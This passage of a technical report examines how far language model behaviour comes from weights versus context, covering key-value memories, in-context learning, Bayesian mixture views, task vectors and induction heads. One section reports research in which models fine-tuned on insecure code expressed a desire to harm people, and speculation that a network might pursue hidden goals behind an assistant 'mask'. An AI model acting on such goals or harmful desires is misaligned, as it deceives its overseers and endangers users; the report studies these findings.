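# Stored patterns and context in language models: how far behaviour can be explained by what the weights hold

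## Weights, context and what the question asks

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model's behaviour still changes with the input, so the same weights can produce a sonnet after one request and a bug fix after another.

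A common description of language models is that training stores statistical regularities in the weights, which stay inactive until a context activates them. "Context" here means all the tokens the model conditions on: instructions, examples, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. People use this description to make at least three different claims, and whether it is right depends on which one they mean.

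In symbols, a model with fixed weights defines a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each output $y$ in each context $x$. Long outputs come one token at a time, and each new token joins the context for the next:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training begins with random weights and a huge body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Later rounds of training, for instance on answers that people have rated, use the same method to adjust the weights towards a different target. After training, the weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones, because nothing in the context reaches the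 model's long-term parameters.

### How a transformer uses its weights

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds its result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. The numbers the model computes during a run are its activations. They depend on the context, whereas the weights are the same in every run.

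A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For the vector $h_t$ at position $t$, an attention head gives each position $s$ up to $t$ a share

$$a_{ts} \propto \exp\big((W_K h_s)\cdot(W_Q h_t)\big)$$

and adds $\sum_s a_{ts}\, W_O W_V h_s$ to the residual stream at $t$. The four matrices $W$ are weights and never change. The shares $a_{ts}$ do: every new text produces its own pattern of which positions feed which. So even at this level a fixed network does not mean a fixed flow of information.

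The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time and holds about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, its output is a sum over units,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each unit as a memory. The key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the text so far. If the pattern is present, the unit adds its value $v_i$ to the residual stream, and if it is absent the unit adds nothing. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

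The key-value reading is the most literal version of "patterns that lie idle until a context activates them", so it matters how well the evidence supports it. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 training passages that most activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled key. One key in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that ends partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Some values favour the word that often comes next in their keys' passages. For example, a value in layer 15 favours the token "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key.

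That match is unusual, though. In layers 1 to 10, the value's top-ranked token almost never agreed with the word that followed the key's top passage. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, so most units stay idle, as the description requires. But the layer's prediction usually combines hundreds of active units, and no single unit stores it. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. The exceptions tended to be common words and very short inputs, where Geva and colleagues suspect that a single unit may hold the answer. The reading remains in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

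### Learning in context and learning in weights

Brown and colleagues put an instruction, a few worked examples or both into GPT-3's context and had the model continue the text, without changing its weights. They called this "in-context learning", which earlier models had done only weakly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. This report uses the term for such improvements in behaviour, which come from information in the context without any change to the weights. In-weights learning is a change in behaviour caused by training, which alters the weights.

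Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. To test in-context learning, they used two kinds of character that were absent from the training data and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so only the examples in the context showed which label belonged to which kind. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and kept the ninth character's kind out of the context, so the answer could come only from the weights.

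The two channels also differ in capacity. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on $P$ weights of $b$ bits each can store at most $bP$ bits, however much data is used. If the fine-tuning covers the whole model, what it adds shares those bits with everything the model learned before. The model's memory of a context starts afresh with each new context and overwrites nothing.

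The term "in-weights learning" can mislead. Much of the literature uses it narrowly, for what *Dual Process Learning* (2024), following earlier work by Reddy, calls "query-response relationships encoded in the weights". But the ability to learn from context also comes from training and is stored in the weights. On a related point, a footnote by Brown and colleagues leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognises tasks it met in training.

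### Three claims

The weakest claim is that a model's weights contain all its behaviour in the sense that they determine how it would respond to any context. This is true, because a model with fixed weights is a function from contexts to probabilities, but it is almost uninformative. In the same sense, a pocket calculator contains the product of any two four-digit numbers, and an untrained network with random weights contains the gibberish it would produce. If someone makes up a string of forty random letters and a model repeats it on request, the weights contained the repetition in this sense before the string existed. No experiment on a fixed-weight model could count against the claim, so it is a poor basis for other conclusions.

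A more substantial claim, and one that can be false, is that training stored the particular behaviour and the context selects it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a set of random sources. Each source generated sequences of ten possible symbols, with the probability of the next symbol depending only on the current one. When there were few sources, the trained network used the sequence to identify its source, then retrieved that source's probabilities from its weights. When there were many, the network estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for sources that were not in its training data. For numbers in between, the network estimated the probabilities at first, then gradually shifted to retrieving them with more training. The weights are fixed at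 test time and the conditional claim holds in both cases, but the storage claim fits only the network that memorised its sources.

The third claim, legibility, is that someone could find the behaviour in the weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues did this for very small transformers that have attention but no MLPs. They multiplied weight matrices together to get tables of which tokens raise the probability of which others. The tables also show some of the model's mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", the way it factors the three words means it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". Geva and colleagues could project a value onto the vocabulary using the weights alone, but they had to run the model over its training text to learn which pattern a key detects.

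What the weights store can differ from what someone can work out by inspecting them. A fact might be in the weights but so spread out that nobody can find it except by prompting the model. Someone might also find a general rule in the weights and use it to predict a response that was never stored, such as the model's response to a word that nobody has invented yet.

### A table and a rule

Suppose a model contains a table of word pairs, with a row that says "Obama" follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues found entries of this sort in the simplest path through their models, where a token's vector goes straight to the output. A single matrix can hold the whole table. Give each token $i$ an input vector $u_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, all nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space are. Then set

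$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad v_j^{\top} W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$$

and the matrix returns, for any token, how strongly each other token goes with it. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that gradient descent produces matrices of this form when the token vectors are fixed.

Suppose the model also contains a rule that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Attention heads called induction heads carry out this rule. Take a text that has already mentioned Barack Obama and an invented person, Mirel Tovash. When "Barack" appears again, the table and the rule both predict "Obama". When "Mirel" appears again, the table has no row for it, but the rule predicts "Tovash" by copying from earlier in the text, so it can complete both names without storing either. The first time "Barack" appears in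 a text, the rule has nothing to copy, and the prediction comes from the table.

Bietti and colleagues built this contrast into training data. Most pairs of characters followed the same statistics in every sequence, but a few trigger characters received a new partner in each one. Once a trigger and its partner had appeared together, a one-layer transformer predicted the partner about 55% of the time. Two-layer transformers, which have enough layers to implement the rule, did so 95% to 99% of the time.

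In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) separated the table from the rule in one small trained network by testing it on pairs that appeared only in the context and on memorised pairs that were absent from the context.

| What Musat and colleagues kept | Accuracy on pairs given in context | Accuracy on memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|
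| The whole network | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Only the table | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Only the rule | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The 0.22 is surprising because the table alone is almost perfect on memorised pairs, yet the full network, which includes that table, gets most of them wrong. The rule probably keeps favouring an answer from the context and outweighs the table. If so, an association can be stored intact and be easy to isolate, but still seldom affect behaviour.

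Randomly swapping tokens across the whole vocabulary, with the same swaps applied everywhere, distinguishes a stored procedure from a stored association. A procedure that only checks whether a token is the same as an earlier one still works, because the swaps don't change which tokens match. A table of associations still works only if the swaps map its pairs onto one another. *Dual Process Learning* describes a practical version of this test, which replaces a word's vector with a random one and checks whether the model can still do the task. The distinction is less sharp at the level of individual matrices, because those that implement the procedure also store links, such as the link from each position to the one before it, though these links don't involve particular words.

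These are toy networks, and a large model surely mixes the two. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) suggests one plausible mixture, in which the weights hold statistics of short word sequences and the context adjusts how much each earlier token counts. The weights could not hold statistics for all long sequences, because the data needed to learn them grows exponentially with length.

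The phrase "learned regularities that a context activates" describes both the table and the rule, since training put both into the weights and neither does anything without a suitable context. But the table contained the answer, which the context selected, while the rule was a way of getting the answer from the context. A good part of the disagreement about language models comes from calling both "regularities", which obscures this difference.

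### Five views and four questions

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists several explanations of in-context learning alone, including inference about a hidden task, the work of induction heads, and a learning algorithm that runs inside the network. Five broader views underlie these and similar proposals. The selection view treats a prompt as evidence about which learned pattern applies, and Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give it a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. On the procedural view, the weights contain general operations such as copying, and the context supplies what they operate on. A third view is that context and weight changes are interchangeable. It is based on results like that of Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), who show in *Learning without training*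 that running a transformer block with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered MLP weights. A fourth, more philosophical view treats behaviour as a disposition, like the solubility of salt, that belongs to weights and context together. The fifth, deflationary view is that all of this behaviour is only text statistics.

They disagree on four questions. The first is whether context can teach a model a mapping it did not have, or only select among those it has. The second is whether there are behaviours that no prompt can bring out of a given set of weights. The third is whether anyone can read a model's conditional behaviour from the weights alone, at a scale that matters. The fourth is whether the same information has the same effect in the prompt as in the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found cases where it does not, in *Transformers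 generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

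## The view that context selects among patterns already learned

If GPT-3's context contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the most probable next word is "Polish". On the selection view, the model learns nothing about nationalities from the two examples. Its training data included many short biographies, in which a nationality often follows a name, and some of them were presumably about Marie Curie. The examples only raise the probability that this text pairs names with nationalities rather than occupations or birthplaces.

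Xie and colleagues, whose example this is, call such a hidden property of a text a latent concept. It can be a topic, a format or a task. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions it would make under each concept $c$, in proportion to how probable the context $x$ makes that concept:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The term $p(c \mid x)$ is the posterior probability of the concept. Without context, it equals the prior $p(c)$. Training fixes the prior and the predictions under each concept, so the context can change only the posterior. The context has selected a concept once that concept has nearly all of the posterior probability.

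### Why training would produce a mixture

Training rewards a model for predicting tokens and never mentions concepts, so the view needs an argument that a trained model would behave like this formula. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set one out. Suppose the training text comes from many sources. For each sequence, chance picks a source $c$ with probability $p(c)$, and that source generates the tokens. Over all sources, a sequence $x$ has probability $q(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$. The training loss is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model, and it splits into two parts:

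$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log q(x)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So the lowest possible loss belongs to a model that matches $q$, and the next-token predictions of $q$ are

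$$q(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \sum_c p(x_n \mid x_{<n}, c)\, p(c \mid x_{<n}), \qquad p(c \mid x_{<n}) \propto p(x_{<n} \mid c)\, p(c)$$

where $x_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before the $n$th. This is the mixture formula again, with Bayes' rule supplying the posterior. Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point that a trained model does not explicitly run the rule over a written-down prior. It only has to give the same predictions as something that did.

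The derivation holds if the network is flexible enough to represent $q$ and training finds the minimum. Genewein and colleagues accept that real models may meet neither condition, and that people also use them on inputs unlike the training data. They expect better models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal.

A model can also have almost the lowest possible loss and still respond badly to rare contexts, because the divergence counts each context in proportion to how often it occurs in training. Prompts that list worked examples are rare contexts, since ordinary text such as a biography seldom goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a Bayesian predictor can cope with such prompts if each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The probability of every rival concept then shrinks exponentially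 with the number of examples, and the predictions become as accurate as possible. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in the training data.

They also trained small networks on synthetic documents, each generated from one of a set of concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the networks learned from context only when the training data had this concept structure. The theory does not explain why larger networks learned better from context than smaller ones with the same training loss. Training loss alone therefore does not determine how well a network learns from context. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) likewise warns that good average loss is not enough to infer Bayesian behaviour.

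Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, reach a similar conclusion without starting from concepts. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position, so it is lowest when every prediction is as good as the preceding tokens allow. For any source whose statistics do not change over time, the average uncertainty about the next token cannot grow as the context gets longer, and it usually shrinks. A well-trained model must therefore predict later tokens better than early ones. Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as this fall in loss, and in this sense it follows from next-token training, whatever the architecture.

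How far the loss falls depends on the data. If all the training sequences are tosses of one biased coin, earlier tosses carry no information that the weights lack, and the loss stays flat. If each sequence comes from one of several sources, the early tokens help identify the source. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on two kinds of filler text, one that mentioned Mr. Dursley and one that mentioned Mr. Wonka. Once a name had appeared, the model predicted the same name after "Mr." with high confidence. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, learned to do the same.

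Their experiments with many coins bring out a less obvious consequence, that performance on one source depends on all the others in the training data. Take coins whose bias can be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the mixture's probability for another head is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A single head moves the predicted probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If the coin is fair, the expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75 before later tosses bring it down. Riechers and colleagues found this initial rise in trained transformers. They acknowledge that their argument covers only sources like those in training. Lowering the loss is also a lesser achievement than picking up a new task from examples.

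### A gradual update that looks like a switch

Suppose a model gives an unusual task a prior probability of 0.001, and each example in the context is four times more likely under that task than under the alternatives. The odds of that task start at 1 to 999 and quadruple with every example.

| Examples in context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the unusual task | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

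Each example raises the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, 1.39. Because the prior was low, the probability stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply through the middle of its range. Someone who tried three examples would conclude that the model could not do the task, and someone who tried eight would conclude that it could, although nothing special happens in between. With a prior of 0.1, two examples would be enough to raise the probability above one half.

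Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether large models follow curves of this shape. They used five personas that chat models rarely adopt by default: one each with psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic traits, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona they had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. They put up to 128 questions into the context, all answered as the persona would answer them, and measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a new question in the same way.

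At the same time they varied activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Their vector was the average difference between the activations for answers that fit the persona and answers that don't. For $N$ examples and a steering vector of strength $m$, their model of the posterior is

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

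where $b$ is the log odds before any examples or steering, $a$ is the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The table above is the case with $b = -6.9$, $\gamma = 1.39$ and no steering or discount. In that case, steering that added 2.8 to the log odds would save two examples, moving the crossover from five to three.

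After fitting the four constants, Bigelow and colleagues predicted behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples, but the equation fitted it equally well (0.98). The equation fitted less well for traits that the model already showed readily, such as openness (0.87).

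The correlations are high, but the equation is a logistic regression on $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$, which would fit many S-shaped processes. The assumption that the effects of steering and examples add could easily have failed. For instance, steering might have had a larger effect in long contexts than in short ones, but to a good approximation it didn't. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence, but the data cannot distinguish this from other interpretations, because steering and examples are both terms in the same sum. The equation describes averages over many prompts better than single responses. It also fails under very strong steering, where answers fell to chance however many examples the context held. In one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

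### Task vectors

If a context selects a task, something in the activations should carry that selection from the examples to the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for it in prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the final query with an unrelated word, "Plum", ran the model, and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The examples could affect the second run only through that vector, which had been computed from a prompt that didn't contain "Corn".

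Hendel and colleagues replaced the examples in the context with a vector for the task. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. The vector also overrode examples of a different task. When the context showed how to turn each letter into the next one in the alphabet and the researchers inserted the vector for capitalising, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

 

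The country-to-capital vector shows why this counts as selection. It comes from a handful of examples but also works for other countries, so the capitals must come from the weights. When Hendel and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities". For the vector for translation from French, the top tokens included "English", which did not appear in the prompt.

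Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which no longer define a task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on proper examples. A few heads did the most to restore the right answer. They then summed the average outputs of the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and added the result to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, this raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

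The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J almost never gave an antonym, but with the antonym vector added it gave one 55% of the time. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that earlier layers use it to compute the antonym. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in a computer program, which triggers a procedure stored elsewhere.

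Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found evidence in Gemma and Qwen models against a simple version of this picture, in which the model settles on a task and keeps a steady record of it. A simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the activations at almost any formatting token. But vectors that made the model do the task in a fresh run appeared almost only at the colon just before the answer. These vectors improved with more examples, as a posterior should, but their effect often faded as the answer got longer. If a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon covered only the first, and representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. For two counting tasks, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples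 gave.

These results are consistent with the mixture formula, which describes a model's predictions but not how the network computes them. They do mean that a single vector carries the selection only for simple tasks, and only briefly. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a rival account of the vector, conjecturing that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it may be closer to a summary of the context than to a pointer to a stored task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) fits the mixture formula better. It reports that a model can perform several tasks in superposition from one prompt, as one would expect when the examples leave the posterior divided between tasks.

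### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea of selection by context to selection by training. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit earlier writers with the basic idea. On their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training on a large body of text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Users of the product mostly interact with that character, and its traits largely explain the product's behaviour.

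A stricter version, which Marks and colleagues discuss but do not fully endorse, treats fine-tuning itself as Bayesian conditioning. Each training episode is evidence about what sort of character would give response $y$ to input $x$:

$$p(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, \text{character})\; p(\text{character})$$

This would explain some odd results. Models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests later expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training raises the probability of malicious characters. When the requests in the training data ask for insecure code, a helpful character would write the same code, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear. The response $y$ is the same in both cases, but the change in the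 request $x$ changes what $y$ implies about the character who wrote it.

Some evidence comes from models' internal activations. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls this kind of misbehaviour is also active on pre-training text that quotes morally dubious characters. Other researchers found directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy, and both prompts and fine-tuning move a model along them. An axis that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that the features post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

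Other observations count against the strict version. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same model before post-training usually produced the two outcomes about equally often. Because the coin toss was in the user's turn, pure text prediction gives no reason to favour either outcome. Post-training also creates some new features, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

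Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the Assistant character explains the system's behaviour. At one end of the range of positions they describe, the underlying network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, a view often pictured as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction. At the other end, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, post-training might add a simple router that switches between characters, and the switching could serve an aim that no single character has. Which position is right depends partly on how much post-training teaches from scratch, and the evidence on that is mixed. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, but small models seem to acquire new ability at chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training runs would leave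 more room for goals outside any character.

### What the view forbids

Marks and colleagues attribute some un-human-like errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the limited ability of the network that simulates the Assistant. They may well be right, but their explanation shows how easily this kind of theory can accommodate cases that don't seem to fit. The problem is worse for the bare mixture formula, because every model satisfies it. If a single concept is defined as "whatever this model does" and given probability 1, the formula holds exactly. A posterior over concepts explains nothing if a theorist can add a new concept for every new behaviour.

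The view rules out several outcomes once its holder says in advance what the concepts are and how they generate text. A concept with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, so no number of examples can produce a task outside the mixture. Experiments with random and flipped labels bear on this, as do attempts to prompt a network trained on coin flips into predictions it never learned. If each concept generates its examples independently, their order cannot matter, because the probability of the set under each concept is the product of the individual probabilities, which is the same in any order.

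A third prohibition concerns text that the model generates itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of 100 patients. Someone could ask a model to predict the next patient's result directly. Or they could have it invent results for other patients first, add those to the context, and then ask. The invented results contain no new information, so on average over many such runs the prediction should stay the same. For a Bayesian predictor of independent draws $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ it must:

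$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it on simple synthetic data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It held over short stretches of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data at the rate Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

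This at least answers the objection that the view is compatible with any result, because a specific version of it made predictions that failed. Later work is more divided. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites findings that models weight evidence by its position in the context and are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) cites controlled studies in which models came close to Bayesian updating once they had enough evidence. According to *Position* (2026), the tests are sensitive to prompt wording and to a mismatch between the assumed statistical model and the real one.

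The mismatch is serious because order nearly always matters in real text, so a perfect Bayesian trained on real text would have to allow for sources whose statistics change along the way. Given a list of coin tosses, it might reasonably give recent ones more weight, and its continuations might drift. The tests by Falck and colleagues refute the hypothesis that large models treat such lists as independent draws, but they do not refute a mixture over richer sources. That richer hypothesis is very hard to test for large models, because nobody can write down the sources behind their training data. The discount $\alpha$ in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues likewise departs from exact Bayesian inference over independent examples, which would not need it. They included it because earlier work had found that models' learning from context slows down in this way. The mixture is therefore best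 treated as a good approximation to the average behaviour of large models, though it can be an exact and testable theory of small networks with known sources.

Even where the mixture is exact, it may not support the claim that the patterns were already stored. The network trained on coins of every bias was probably never trained on a coin with a bias of exactly 0.2371, but after enough tosses of one, its predictions will be close to right. In the formula, this is selection from a continuous family of concepts. But the network could simply be counting $k$ heads in $n$ tosses and computing $(k+1)/(n+2)$, with no stored entry for any coin. The networks of Gibson and colleagues differed in the same way, since they retrieved their sources when there were few and estimated them from the sequence when there were many. A posterior can describe both retrieval and estimation.

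## The view that weights store procedures and context supplies the content

On the procedural view, models normally estimate from the context, as the coin-counting network does, and their weights mostly store procedures for producing behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. The best evidence comes from attention heads that copy from the context, and from small networks that fit lines to examples that were not in their training data.

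### How an induction head works

Given the made-up sequence "zib kor mal zib", a model with induction heads will favour "kor" as the next token, because "kor" followed the first "zib". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together to do this.

At each position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. In the later layer, the head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "zib", and compares it with these previous-token identities.

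| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier layer | Does the mark match "zib"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zib | none | no |
| 2 | kor | preceded by "zib" | yes |
| 3 | mal | preceded by "kor" | no |
| 4 | zib | preceded by "mal" | no |

Only position 2 matches, so nearly all the attention goes there. The head then copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "kor". The matrix $W_K$ reads the mark, $W_Q$ reads the current token, and $W_O W_V$ passes on the attended token. None of these matrices needs to store any information about "kor" following "zib".

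A single ordinary layer can't do this, because the key at position 2 would depend only on "kor" and its position, not on "zib". Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous position's key. One-layer models normally learn very little from context, but with this change they learned from it much as deeper models do.

Induction heads apply the rule whether or not it improves the prediction. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there and better at predicting later repetitions of "Dursleys".

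### How much of in-context learning is copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, and induction heads formed in the same window. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, the only evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time, and they concede that something else could explain the timing. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one result.

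They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also match more abstract patterns. One of these, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the next word of the translation. Another handles lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The same match-and-copy procedure seems to work on similar meanings as well as on identical tokens, but a few examples don't show how common this is.

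Later work removed heads from pretrained models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on new token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. However, the sequences were artificial, which is the most favourable setting for copying.

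*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that, over 19 ordinary language tasks with worked examples, the heads behind the function vectors of Todd and colleagues mattered more than induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three differently built models, but the reverse for Olsson's measure, the improvement in prediction along a text. Removing induction heads damaged that improvement more, and the damage grew with position. Induction heads may well be the main mechanism for this improvement and a secondary one for learning from worked examples, although people call both in-context learning. Since function vectors bring out existing abilities, few-shot learning looks more like selecting among those abilities than Olsson and colleagues supposed. The two kinds of head are not sharply distinct,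 though, because function-vector heads also tend to score fairly high on tests for induction.

Copying from context depends on MLPs as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined, and removing the strongest one impaired copying. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

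*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) masked selected positions during training to try to prevent models from learning to copy. Accuracy on a copying test fell by 66% in one version and 89% in another, but the models still learned to do tasks from examples when the context did not contain an answer to copy. This counts against the idea that induction heads underlie everything else, but not against the wider procedural view, since copying need not be the only procedure. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a richer one. It trained transformers on algebra problems in which no symbol has a fixed meaning, so a stored association between particular symbols would be useless. The networks learned to manipulate the symbols by their role in the problem.

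### Fitting a line to examples

An induction head can return only what the context contains, but in regression the right answer usually appears in neither the context nor the training data.

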